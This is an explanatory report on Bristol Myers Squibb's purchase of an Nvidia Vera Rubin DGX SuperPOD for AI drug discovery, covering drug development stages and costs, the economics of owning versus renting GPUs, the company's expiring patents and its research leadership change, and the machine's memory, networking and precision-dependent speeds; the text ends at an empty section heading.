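# Bristol Myers Squibb's Nvidia supercomputer and AI drug discovery

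## How is a new drug found, and what do computers do in the search?

Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS) is a large American drugmaker, and Nvidia is the leading maker of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). On 20 July 2026, BMS said it was buying Nvidia's latest computing system to help it discover and develop drugs with AI, as BNN Bloomberg's *Bristol Myers buys Nvidia’s latest AI computing system for drug research* (2026) reported. The companies expect researchers to have access in the first quarter of 2027, according to BioPharma Dive's *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry’s most-powerful supercomputer* (2026). How much such a machine helps a drugmaker depends on how much of the drugmaker's work is calculation rather than waiting for experiments.

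A new drug starts as an idea about a disease and, if all goes well, becomes an approved medicine a decade or more later. An imaginary pill that prevents blood clots can illustrate the steps.

### Choosing a target

The company first needs a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug will act on. For the clot pill, it could be factor Xa, a protein central to the chain of reactions that forms a clot. Scientists pick a possible target based on genetic or biochemical evidence linking it to the disease. They then validate it, which means confirming that the target is involved in the disease and that changing its activity will help, according to the review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*.

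Computers are good at one part of this search, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that determines which molecules can attach to it. Measuring the shape with X-rays commonly takes six months and costs $50,000 to $250,000 or more, according to *How AI Is Breaking the Gridlock in Early-Stage Drug Research*, an article from the industry association California Life Sciences. AI programs now predict the shapes of almost all known proteins from their amino acid chains alone.

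Scientists cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient. Santoro (2026), in an opinion article for the website ProMarket, argues that this is harder to predict than chemistry because chemistry has firm physical rules and huge stores of past results, whereas scientists have mapped the causes of disease only in fragments. Experiments in cells and animals can make a target more plausible, but the company learns whether it chose correctly only when patients take the drug, years later.

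### Finding a molecule that sticks

Chemists then look for hits, molecules that attach to the target and affect it. The review *Digital Alchemy* describes the traditional method, high-throughput screening, in which robots test a library of more than 100,000 compounds on plates with 96 to 1,536 tiny wells and record which wells show activity. Very few compounds are active. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* gives the example of a screen against an opioid receptor that found 51 active compounds among 284,220, or about one in 5,600. That rate is low even for screening, but the same paper puts the likely rate for most targets at 0.1% or less.

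Robots can also test only the molecules a lab has in stock. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* puts the number of possible drug-like molecules with up to 30 atoms between 10^20 and 10^24, far more than anyone could ever make. Virtual screening uses software to search beyond the lab's stock. In docking, the most common version, a program places a three-dimensional model of each molecule in the target's pocket in many positions and scores the fit. Docking libraries contain millions to billions of molecules.

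If one docking takes ten seconds on one processor core, docking ten billion molecules takes more than 3,000 years. A company therefore needs a great many processors or a quicker approximation, such as an AI model that estimates the score without doing the docking. The score is itself only an estimate of how strongly a molecule binds, and a method that wrongly passes one molecule in a million would still produce 10,000 false hits from a library that size. Chemists therefore make a small number of the best-scoring molecules and test them in laboratory wells.

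### Turning a hit into a drug candidate

A hit for factor Xa still needs work before it can become a drug. It may bind too weakly, attach to other proteins as well, or break down in the liver within minutes. Chemists try to fix such faults through lead optimisation. They design a batch of variants of a promising molecule, make and test them, and use the results to design the next batch.

*Back to the future of lead optimization* (Mas, Filoche-Rommé and colleagues, 2026) describes this work using partial records from four past projects at the drugmaker Sanofi. The records cover 388 to 1,015 compounds per project, over periods from about two years to just over six. Project teams typically met every one to three months to decide which compounds to make next. The longest project targeted factor Xa.

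Its team had a written profile of the molecule it wanted. The first requirement was potency, which meant the molecule had to occupy half of the target at a concentration of about three billionths of a mole per litre or lower. It also had to dissolve well enough in water and, when mixed with water and an oily solvent, become roughly 30 to 3,000 times more concentrated in the solvent than in the water. This ratio affects how a drug moves through the body. These aims conflict because a change that improves potency often makes a molecule less soluble, as Henderson (2026) points out in *AI-driven lead optimization*.

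To compare molecules that are good in different ways, Mas and colleagues convert each property into a mark between 0.05 and 1 and combine the marks into a single score. In the factor Xa project, potency counts three times as much as solubility or oil preference, so the score is the fifth root of potency × potency × potency × solubility × oil preference. A molecule with a mark of 0.05 for solubility and 1 for the other two properties scores about 0.55. If the 0.05 is for potency instead, the molecule scores about 0.17.

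Computers can save laboratory work here. If a model predicts each property from a molecule's structure, chemists can score thousands of variants by computer and make only the best few. Mas and colleagues do not train a model for a property until the project has tested at least 100 compounds for it. Henderson notes that predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data. Chemists therefore still decide which molecules to make, and they use assays to check the predictions.

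About half of discovery programmes never produce a candidate for animal testing. Those that do can take more than 4.5 years and $13.5 million on average, according to *DrugGym*, a paper on simulating drug discovery. Variational AI's *100 AI-generated molecules are worth a 1,000,000 molecule high-throughput screen* divides the same total into about one year and $1 million for finding hits and 3.5 years and $12.5 million for improving them. The company has a commercial interest in AI-generated molecules, and its figures go back to a 2010 estimate, but the proportions fit the Sanofi records in that finding molecules that bind takes less time than improving them.

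### Animals, then people

Before anyone takes the clot pill, the company has to test it in cells and animals for harm and for signs that it works. It then asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to start human trials. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* describes this sequence. Computer models can flag molecules whose structures resemble known poisons, which helps the company drop bad candidates early. A drug still has to be tested in a living body, where it is exposed to thousands of proteins other than its target.

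Phase 1 trials mainly test safety. According to the FDA, they enroll 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients and last several months. Researchers watch how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 trials give the drug to as many as several hundred patients to look for first signs of benefit. Phase 3 trials use a larger group to test whether the benefit is real. UNC's *Summary of the clinical trial phases* says they typically involve 300 to 3,000 people and last one to four years.

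A computer can help plan all this. It can search patient data for biomarkers, measurable signs such as a gene variant or the level of a protein in the blood, that predict who will respond to the drug. A company can then recruit those patients. The prediction remains a guess until a trial compares people who took the drug with people who did not. A faster computer also doesn't shorten the months each patient must spend on treatment.

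*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives the best recent averages for the whole sequence, based on trial contracts and FDA records for 2000 to 2018.

| Stage | Average length (months) | Months until next stage starts | People per trial | Cash cost ($ million, 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical (discovery and animal tests) | 31.2 | 31.2 | – | 11.8 |
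| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 | 51 | 7.1 |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 235 | 21.0 |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 630 | 89.3 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 (to approval) | – | 2.6 |

The phases overlap, since a company may begin Phase 2 before it has finished Phase 1. The total time is therefore the sum of the third column, which is 117 months, or a little under ten years. Phases last longer than the single studies that the FDA and UNC describe, partly because a company often runs more than one trial in a phase. Phase 3 averages 2.66 trials, according to *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), the longer government report on the same model.

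### What the whole process costs

For one drug that succeeds at every step, the costs in the table add up to about $132 million, or $172.7 million with studies after approval. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the cost at $515.8 million when they include molecules that fail, and at $879.3 million when they also count the return that the money could have earned elsewhere.

The non-clinical stage makes up 7% of the first of these three sums and 40% of the last. The share rises because a company pays for early research on every molecule, including the great majority that never reach the market, and pays years before it sells anything.

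Industry figures are higher. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), from the European drugmakers' association EFPIA, puts the time from first synthesis to market at 12 to 13 years and the cost at about $3.3 billion in 2022 dollars. It also states that only one or two of every 10,000 substances synthesised in laboratories become medicines. Its cost estimate uses a method that relies on data volunteered by drug companies, whereas Sertkaya and colleagues calculated theirs from the cost per trial patient and left out some large items, such as developing the manufacturing process. The evidence allows little more precision than a range from under $1 billion to over $3 billion.

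The non-clinical figures are the weakest in the table. Sertkaya and Berger found no published data on what this stage costs per molecule, so they assumed it was 44.6% of the cost of trials, a ratio from an older study of confidential company data. They also assumed the stage takes 31.2 months for every kind of disease. They count from when chemists synthesise the compound, which may be why their figure is so much shorter than the 4.5 years in *DrugGym* or the six years of the factor Xa project. Rory Kelleher, who leads Nvidia's life sciences business development, told BioPharma Dive that BMS sees a chance to make early discovery more efficient, but that part of the process has the poorest figures, which makes it harder to judge whether the purchase has improved it.

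### Small and large molecules

The clot pill is a small molecule. It has a few dozen atoms, and chemists can build it step by step from simpler chemicals. Small molecules can often pass from the gut into the blood and on into cells. They accounted for 62% of Phase 1 trials in 2025, down from 72% in 2016, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

Most of the rest are large molecules. The best known are antibodies, proteins that the immune system uses to recognise intruders and that drug companies can redesign to attach to a chosen target. An antibody has thousands of atoms, and living cells have to produce it. Patients usually get antibodies by injection because digestion would destroy them. They mostly act on targets outside cells or on cell surfaces.

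The design problem also changes, because scientists choose which of 20 amino acids to put at each position in a chain rather than how to arrange atoms. Ten positions alone allow about ten trillion combinations. Models can propose sequences and predict how tightly they will bind. Santoro gives the example of Absci, a company that tests fewer than a hundred computer designs, whereas the older approach screened libraries of millions. Scientists still need laboratory tests to find out whether cells can produce the antibody in quantity, and trials to find out whether patients' immune systems tolerate it. BMS plans to use its new machine for both kinds of molecule, according to NVIDIA's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry’s Most Advanced AI Factory*.

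### Training, inference and simulation

The same NVIDIA article lists three uses for the machine: training models, running predictions and powering AI agents. All three run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that do the same calculation on many numbers at once, while an ordinary processor has fewer, more powerful cores that handle varied instructions one after another. GPUs were designed to draw images, but AI models need the same kind of arithmetic.

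An AI model is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs the calculation on an example with a known answer, such as a molecule whose solubility a chemist has measured, and compares the result with that answer. It then shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole data set many times. Inference means using the trained model on new cases, such as a million molecules that nobody has made. This work splits easily into separate jobs, whereas training a large model occupies many GPUs that must constantly exchange results.

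A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Developers could train one on millions of protein sequences by hiding some amino acids and having it predict the missing ones, then adapt it to antibodies with a few hundred laboratory measurements. This appeals to drug companies because they can use plentiful sequences where measurements are scarce.

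An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out with software tools. If a chemist asked for more soluble versions of the clot molecule, an agent might use one program to generate variants, a second to predict their solubility and a third to dock them in factor Xa, then give the chemist a ranked list. Each step requires more inference, so agents raise the demand for computing even when no one is training a model.

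Drug companies also use computers for physics simulation, which makes different demands on the hardware. To simulate a drug in its target's pocket, a program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. One step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a microsecond takes 500 million steps. Because each step depends on the result of the one before, extra GPUs help only up to a point. Rounding errors can also build up, so simulation programs do at least their most sensitive sums in high precision, often with 64 bits per number, enough for about 16 decimal digits.

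AI models can work with much rougher arithmetic than simulations can, because a small error in one of a billion parameters rarely changes the answer. Many run well with 8 bits per number and some with 4, which allow only 16 different values. Fewer bits also save memory. A model with ten billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes at 64 bits per number and 5 gigabytes at 4. Chip designers can use the same space for a few precise calculations or many rough ones, so a machine's speed in 4-bit arithmetic is a poor guide to how fast it will run a simulation.

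## What did Bristol Myers Squibb buy, and why own it?

In July 2026, BMS ordered a DGX SuperPOD, Nvidia's standard design for a complete AI supercomputer, with computers, network, storage and management software. It will contain eight Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, according to Nvidia. Each is a rack-sized computer that links 72 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, so the machine will have 576 in total. BMS said on 20 July that it would be the first life sciences company to buy a SuperPOD of this generation, BNN Bloomberg reported. BMS did not disclose the price, so outsiders can only estimate whether the purchase is good value.

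Rory Kelleher of Nvidia, the seller, gave PharmaVoice an expected start date of the first quarter of 2027 for an article of 7 August. Bristol Myers Squibb (2026) gave investors no date when it described the deal in its second-quarter results on 30 July. It told them the machine was for running predictive models at scale and training large AI models on the company's own data.

### A full machine

BMS already has a smaller SuperPOD, which its executives described to Reuters reporter Erman as two or three generations behind Vera Rubin. In July 2026, NVIDIA said the system was about three years old. An earlier NVIDIA case study, *Computational Science Accelerates Research Innovation at Bristol Myers Squibb*, gives March 2024 as the month it began operating, two years and four months before the announcement. NVIDIA may have counted the three years from the start of the project.

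The company's first reason for buying another system is that its existing one is full. "We're saturated," Erin Davis, a BMS vice president who oversees research technology, told NVIDIA. She cited very large prediction runs for large molecules, which are now routine at BMS, and the foundation models the company is building for itself. She gave no figures for how busy the GPUs were or how long researchers waited for them. Her team is also responsible for connecting the new system to the old one, so she is not a neutral judge of whether BMS needed it.

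The second reason is to give more scientists access. Until now, only a small group of specialists has used the SuperPOD. Restrictions left over from past acquisitions made it hard to reach from some sites, and using it required deep computing expertise. BMS wants every scientist to be able to use the new machine without waiting or having a personal limit. It plans to combine the two systems into one environment with shared data, open to all its sites. Researchers would be able to start a complex prediction there by asking for it in plain English.

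Payal Sheth, who heads therapeutic discovery sciences at BMS, told NVIDIA that sharing data in this way lets one project learn from another. Results from a programme in Lawrenceville, New Jersey, can feed a model that a team in San Diego uses. That could help most at the start of a project, when a team has tested few compounds of its own. Mas and colleagues at Sanofi waited until they had test results for 100 compounds before training a model to predict a property. Data from older projects might let a team begin sooner if the molecules are similar enough.

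BMS still has to lift the site restrictions, bring its data together and give scientists simpler software, because more GPUs alone will not remove the barriers to access. It could have done all of that with the old machine, but that machine was full, and opening it to thousands of new users would have lengthened the queue. The two reasons therefore depend on each other, and the new system will be less useful if the software and data work runs late.

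It is less clear how quickly BMS can fill the new machine. Greg Meyers, the company's chief digital and technology officer, asked Davis whether she was sure she could saturate it. "Just give us time," she replied, according to NVIDIA. She said her team had already divided the capacity among small and large molecule design, clinical work and digital twins, which are computer models of real things, such as patients. AI agents will add to the load.

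Robert Plenge, the chief research officer, gave a more scientific reason. He told Erman that BMS could cycle through dozens of potential drug candidates early in development, where it might have managed ten before. In the company's announcement, quoted in pharmaphorum's *BMS, NVIDIA to build 'most powerful' AI factory*, he said the goal "isn't speed for its own sake" but a better chance that each programme the company advances is the right one. Looking at more candidates would not show that BMS had met this second aim, because it could still choose badly among them.

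BMS plans to run only some of its AI on hardware it owns. In May 2026 it agreed to deploy Anthropic's AI model, Claude, across research, manufacturing, sales and other departments. PharmaVoice also lists deals that year with Microsoft, for detecting early lung cancer, and with Evinova, for designing clinical trials. A BMS spokesperson described these investments to Fierce Biotech as "complementary components of a broader AI strategy". The SuperPOD's role is to let BMS build and run models from data that other companies do not have.

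### Why BMS moved away from renting

A company that needs GPUs can buy them or rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, which owns and maintains the machines. A buyer without its own data centre can place the machines in a colocation centre, which supplies space, power and cooling to many customers.

BMS had rented cloud computing for research for several years before it bought the first SuperPOD. The cloud was quick to set up and easy to expand, but GPUs became scarce in 2023. According to NVIDIA, cloud prices rose and BMS researchers could not always get the chips they wanted, while AI was changing so fast that the company found it almost impossible to forecast how many it would need. NVIDIA also says that scientists spent time predicting their computing needs and worrying about the bill, and that some experiments never started.

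Bill Mayo, who runs research IT at BMS, said the company built a central system to "guarantee GPU availability". BMS placed the SuperPOD with Equinix, a data centre company that managed the machine, the building and the network connections. A second firm, Mark III Systems, helped BMS staff move from running jobs on a single computer to running them on many at once. BMS got the machine without hiring more system administrators, according to NVIDIA, though it presumably pays Equinix for the work. NVIDIA has not said in its case studies whether Equinix will also host the new system.

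Owning also makes extra experiments cheaper when the machine has free capacity. Renting 100 GPUs for a weekend adds the full rent to a department's bill, while running the same experiment on an owned machine adds little more than the cost of electricity. That encourages scientists to try ideas with a small chance of success, which may be good for research, but it also removes a reason to ask whether a calculation is worth doing.

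### The 55% saving

BMS says the first system also saved money. Brian Wong, its director of research computing, told NVIDIA that the company had achieved "55% overall cost savings compared to the prior model", meaning its earlier way of obtaining computing power.

Neither Wong nor NVIDIA describes that earlier arrangement, which might have been cloud rental alone or a mixture of rental and older machines that BMS owned. They also do not say what year the prices are from, whether the comparison is for the same amount of work, or whether it includes staff and Equinix's fees. Wong mentions cheaper movement of data in the same sentence, so some of the saving may not come from GPUs.

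The saving from owning depends heavily on which year's rental prices are used. Suppose a batch of work cost $100 to run on rented GPUs during the 2023 shortage and $45 on the SuperPOD, a saving of 55%. If rents then halved, the same batch would cost $50 in the cloud, and owning would save only 10%. If rents rose, the saving would be larger than 55%.

NVIDIA's newer case study, *Bristol Myers Squibb Scales AI Across R&D to Accelerate Next-Generation Medicines*, repeats the 55% figure in the same line as a claim about the Vera Rubin system's energy efficiency. The figure was already in the earlier case study, which covers only the first SuperPOD, so it is not a forecast for the second.

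### When owning is cheaper

The choice between owning and renting depends mainly on how much of the time the GPUs are busy. An owner pays about the same whether a GPU works or sits idle, while a renter pays only for the hours used. Owning is therefore cheaper when

share of hours in use > lifetime cost per GPU ÷ (hourly rent × hours in lifetime)

The right-hand side is the cost of owning a GPU divided by the cost of renting one around the clock. If owning costs half as much, the owner has to keep the GPU busy more than half the time to save money.

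BMS has not published its costs, and large customers negotiate their own rents, so the prices here are assumptions. Suppose each GPU costs $70,000 to buy, including its share of the racks, network and storage, and $6,000 a year to run, including power, space, staff and repairs. That comes to $100,000 over five years. Renting an equally fast GPU at an assumed $5 an hour would cost $219,000 for all 43,800 hours in those five years. At these prices, owning saves money if BMS uses its GPUs more than 46% of the time ($100,000 divided by $219,000), or about 11 hours a day.

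The table shows the share of hours the machine must be in use for owning it to cost the same as renting. That share depends heavily on the rental price and on how many years the machine stays useful.

| Hourly rent | Machine kept three years ($88,000 per GPU) | Machine kept five years ($100,000 per GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | Renting is always cheaper | 76% |
| $5 | 67% | 46% |
| $8 | 42% | 29% |

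The purchase price matters as much. If the hardware cost $140,000 per GPU instead of $70,000, the 46% in the table would become 78%.

These sums leave out resale value, which favours owning, and the cost of paying upfront, which favours renting. They also assume that the rent stays constant, but newer chips do the same work for less, which tends to push down the rent for older ones. If the rent began at $5 and fell by a fifth each year, the break-even share over five years would rise from 46% to 68%. BMS's first system fell two or three generations behind in less than three years, so falling rents are a real risk for an owner. The company plans to keep that system running alongside the new one, which suggests that old GPUs remain useful, at least while the company is short of capacity.

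The same rule helps in judging the 55% claim. With five years of use and a $5 rent, even a GPU in constant use would save its owner only 54%. For BMS to save 55%, owning its GPUs must have cost less than 45% of renting them around the clock, and BMS must have used them heavily. That is quite possible if the baseline was rents during a shortage, but the saving would be much harder to repeat when GPUs are cheap to rent.

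Saving money also conflicts with the promise that nobody will wait. Some GPUs have to be free for a new job to start at once, and free GPUs lower the share of hours in use. BMS can reduce the conflict by giving idle GPUs low-priority work, such as docking a large library of molecules, and pausing it when someone needs an answer quickly. That only helps if the filler work is worth doing, since useless calculations also keep the GPUs busy and count the same in the formula as valuable ones.

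Renting is still better for short peaks. If BMS bought 600 extra GPUs to train a large model for one month a year, it would use them about 8% of the time, far below any figure in the table. A sensible company might own enough GPUs for its steady work and rent the rest. BMS appears to have planned for this, since the first SuperPOD was designed to expand into the cloud when needed.

Davis's account of a saturated system is the best evidence that BMS has enough steady work to justify owning a supercomputer. But Davis was describing a smaller machine, so Meyers was right to ask about filling the new one.

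### Small beside the research budget

At the same assumed prices, 576 GPUs would cost $57.6 million over five years, or about $11.5 million a year. Bristol Myers Squibb (2026) reported research and development expenses of $5.61 billion for the first half of 2026 in its quarterly filing to US regulators, up from $4.84 billion a year earlier. If spending continues at that rate, the machine would account for about 0.1% of the research budget, or about 0.5% if it cost five times as much as assumed.

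One-off items inflate the 2026 figures. In the second quarter, research expenses rose 15% to $2.96 billion, mainly because BMS bought a voucher for a faster FDA review and wrote down the value of some unfinished drugs. BMS says that research spending without such items rose 2% to $2.32 billion. This lower figure hardly changes the machine's share.

BMS spends far more on buying drugs from other companies than on the supercomputer. In the third quarter of 2026 it recorded $1.56 billion in charges for acquired research still in progress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bristol-Myers Squibb Beat Estimates but Cut EPS Guidance in Q3 2026* (2026). That is about 27 times the supercomputer's assumed five-year cost. The charges led BMS to lower its forecast of adjusted earnings for the year to between $6.35 and $6.55 a share. It also raised its revenue forecast to between $49.75 billion and $50.25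 billion, according to Beasley's *Bristol Myers raises 2026 revenue forecast, lowers EPS due to charge* (2026).

So BMS could lose the whole cost of the machine without much effect on its finances. The decisions that scientists make with it matter more. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of Phase 3 at $89.3 million, so taking one poor drug into Phase 3 because of predictions from models trained on the system could cost BMS more than the computer did.

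### The patents that are running out

BMS needs new drugs because it is about to lose its monopoly on two old ones. When a drug's patent ends, competitors can start selling cheaper copies, and sales of the original usually collapse.

Eliquis, a pill that prevents blood clots by blocking factor Xa, brought in $4.48 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Opdivo, a cancer drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, brought in $2.49 billion. Together they made up 54% of the company's $12.97 billion revenue. Patents on both begin to expire around 2028, according to pharmaphorum's *BMS shakes up R&D under CMO Cristian Massacesi* (2026). Eliquis faces generic copies in Europe sooner, and BMS expects this to cut the drug's sales by $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2027, according to Quartr's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Company (BMY) Q4 2025 earnings summary*.

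Sales can fall quickly once a drug faces generic copies. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, sales of two of the company's older blood cancer drugs, Revlimid and Pomalyst, fell 49% and 71% respectively. Eliquis sales are still growing, by 22% over the same period, which makes the company look healthier now but increases the revenue it could lose later.

Sales of BMS's newer products, which it calls its growth portfolio, rose 15% to $7.56 billion in the quarter. Opdivo accounts for a third of that portfolio, so part of it also faces the loss of patents. *Bristol Tops Estimates on New Drugs Ahead of Key Trial Results* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company has responded to the coming losses with cost cuts and acquisitions, including the $14 billion purchase of Karuna Therapeutics. That deal brought it Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug with sales of $63 million in the second quarter.

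Drugs discovered with the supercomputer would come too late to fill the gap. If chemists first made a molecule in January 2027 and it took 117 months to reach the market, the average estimated by Sertkaya and colleagues, BMS would begin selling it in October 2036. The drugs that could replace Eliquis and Opdivo in the next few years are already in trials or beyond them. The FDA approved Zenbexus, for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in 2026 and is due to decide on a related drug, mezigdomide, by 13 May 2027. BMS is also developing milvexian, a possible successor to Eliquis, with Johnson & Johnson.

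The machine might help some of these drugs a little, for example by finding patients likely to respond in a late trial. Its main effect, if it has one, will be on the products BMS sells in the second half of the 2030s. The expiring patents explain why the company wants better ways to find drugs, but investors cannot judge this purchase by the company's revenue in 2028.

### A new head of research

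On 12 November 2026, less than four months after announcing the purchase, BMS said it would merge its research department, which finds new drugs, with its development department, which takes them through human trials. Cristian Massacesi, the chief medical officer and head of development, will lead the combined organisation from 1 January 2027. Plenge will stay through March to help with the transition and then leave the company, according to *Bristol Myers research chief to depart in ‘evolution’ of company’s structure* (Jensen, 2026).

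Plenge joined BMS in 2019, when it bought the drugmaker Celgene for $74 billion, and became chief research officer in 2023. Massacesi arrived in August 2025 from AstraZeneca, where he was chief medical officer and had led cancer drug development. He has more experience testing drugs in patients than discovering them.

The merger of research and development reverses a split that dates from the Celgene purchase. Before the purchase, one executive oversaw both at BMS. Afterwards, Rupert Vessey ran research and early development, and Samit Hirawat ran later development (Robinson, 2026, *Bristol Myers Squibb Unites R&D Under Cristian Massacesi*).

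Chief executive Christopher Boerner said that "traditional boundaries between research and development are collapsing". He expected the new structure to connect scientists with clinical staff, speed up decisions and help BMS adopt new technologies. pharmaphorum reported no indication of whether the change would affect jobs or sites.

Plenge was among the BMS executives who argued publicly for the supercomputer in July. The order of events is not evidence that the purchase had anything to do with his departure, and Boerner's stated reasons for the merger concern the organisation as a whole. Massacesi will be in charge of research when the machine is due to start work, at about the time Plenge leaves.

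## How does the machine work, and how much can it compute?

BMS's new machine has three levels. Each GPU has its own fast memory, 72 GPUs share a rack, and a network joins the eight racks. Data moves more slowly at each successive level, so the machine's usefulness for a job depends on how much data the job moves as well as how fast the chips calculate.

Nvidia is already delivering these systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported the first shipments in August 2026. Sales reached $20 billion in that first quarter, according to Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is almost a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. BMS therefore doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to finish the product, though the sales total doesn't show which customers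 have received their racks.

### The chip and its memory

A Rubin GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, with 336 billion transistors in total, according to NVIDIA. It has 896 tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do most of the computation in AI models. Stacks of very fast memory called HBM4 sit beside the silicon and hold 288 gigabytes.

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet listed this memory's speed as up to 22 terabytes per second, but the company's current specifications list 19.2. Memory suppliers had trouble reaching the original target, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*.

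The cut matters most for language models, including those that drive AI agents. These models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest design the GPU reads every parameter from memory for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each fills 50 gigabytes, which takes 2.6 thousandths of a second to read at 19.2 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per parameter, would take only 4 millionths of a second at the chip's top speed, so the GPU would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many requests together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them.

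### Seventy-two GPUs in a rack

Each rack also contains 36 Vera CPUs, one for every two GPUs. These 88-core processors prepare data, direct the GPUs and run the conventional programs that an AI agent uses as tools. Each CPU can have up to 1.5 terabytes of memory. This memory is slower than HBM4, but the GPUs can reach it through a direct link. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 75 terabytes of "fast memory", the rounded total of up to 54 terabytes attached to the CPUs and 20.7 terabytes on the GPUs.

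Nine switch units connect the GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's own type of link. Any GPU can send data to any other in the rack without going through an ordinary processor. Nvidia currently lists NVLink's speed as 3 terabytes per second for each GPU, down from 3.6 in the June datasheet. PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of a server, carries at most about a twelfth as much.

### Eight racks in a SuperPOD

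Data travels between racks over InfiniBand, a type of network for supercomputers, or a version of Ethernet. Each rack has 144 main network ports, two per GPU, and each port carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction. At eight bits to a byte, a GPU's two ports carry 0.2 terabytes per second each way, or 0.4 in total. NVIDIA now lists 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU. The difference matches the capacity of 36 additional ports on the rack's BlueField chips, which handle jobs such as storage and security.

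A GPU can exchange about 19 terabytes per second with its own memory, 3 with other GPUs in its rack, and less than half a terabyte with other racks. Each connection is six or seven times slower than the one before.

The SuperPOD design adds shared storage and management software called Mission Control, which assigns jobs to GPUs, monitors for coolant leaks and restarts work after faults. Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* describes a configuration of 14 racks and 1,008 GPUs. The BMS machine has 8 racks of 72 GPUs, or 576 in total, which is 57% as many. The server maker Gigabyte offers a package with the same number of racks and GPUs (*NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*).

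### Why large models have to be split

Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. A common training method stores each parameter, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes. One GPU has 0.288 terabytes, so the model needs at least six GPUs, not counting the memory for the training examples.

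Engineers can split each layer of the model across the GPUs. Each GPU calculates a partial result, and the GPUs must combine these results before starting the next layer. A large model has dozens of layers, so the GPUs exchange data dozens of times for every batch of examples, and each exchange can delay the calculation.

Link speed limits how much a GPU can achieve. At 8-bit precision, a Rubin GPU could do about 5,800 operations in the time it takes to move one byte over NVLink, and about 39,000 in the time it takes to move one byte between racks. A job that does fewer operations per byte than these leaves the GPU idle some of the time. Splitting a model across more GPUs increases the idle time because each GPU has less to calculate between exchanges, so beyond some point, adding GPUs hardly shortens the job.

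For this reason, engineers usually keep the slices of one copy of a model within a rack. To use all eight racks, they can put a copy in each and train every copy on different examples. The racks then need to exchange corrections only once per batch. For the 100-billion-parameter model, 16-bit corrections total 200 gigabytes, or 2.8 gigabytes for each of a rack's 72 GPUs. Sending that much over the network takes about 14 milliseconds, a small delay if the batch takes several seconds.

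A model that fills the rack's memory must be divided among GPUs because no single GPU can hold it, so Boyle's claim that NVLink "eliminates the need for model partitioning" within a rack can't be literally true. NVIDIA explains in its description of the chip how each GPU receives a smaller slice when software divides a model among many of them. The faster links make it easier to divide a model efficiently, and good software can spare scientists from doing it themselves.

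Much of BMS's work may not need these links. Docking and predictions from small models split into separate jobs, so they would run about as well on the same GPUs with cheaper connections. The Vera Rubin design is worth its complexity mainly for models too big for one GPU, such as large language models and the largest foundation models BMS wants to train.

### The speed depends on the precision

A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand times more. FP4, FP8 and FP64 are formats that use 4, 8 and 64 bits for each number. The BMS machine's peak speed in each format is NVIDIA's rate for one GPU multiplied by 576.

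| Precision | One GPU (petaflops) | 576 GPUs (exaflops) | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, inference | 50 | 28.8 | Running large language models, including agents |
| FP4, training | 35 | 20.2 | Training models that tolerate very rough numbers |
| FP8 | 17.5 | 10.1 | Training and running many large models |
| FP16 or BF16 | 4 | 2.3 | Models that need finer numbers |
| FP32 | 0.13 | 0.075 | Docking and much of molecular simulation |
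| FP64 | 0.033 | 0.019 | Quantum chemistry and the most sensitive sums in simulations |

The first rate is more than 1,500 times the last. TechRadar's *The battle of the SuperPODs* gives the same 28.8 exaflops for a system with 576 GPUs, but a scientist would approach that speed only on a narrow range of work.

Even for 4-bit inference, the 50 petaflops in the table include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. It can skip them when two numbers in every group of four are zero. NVIDIA labels this rate "sparse". The FP4 training rate is lower because the training rates don't include skipped operations.

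The drop in speed from FP8 to FP16 may matter more to a drug company. When NVIDIA projected how fast Rubin chips would run AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, it assumed BF16, a 16-bit format. The whole BMS machine peaks at 2.3 exaflops at that precision, 8% of its 4-bit peak. Developers can sometimes convert a model to fewer bits, but they have to check that its predictions are still accurate enough.

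### A weaker machine for simulation

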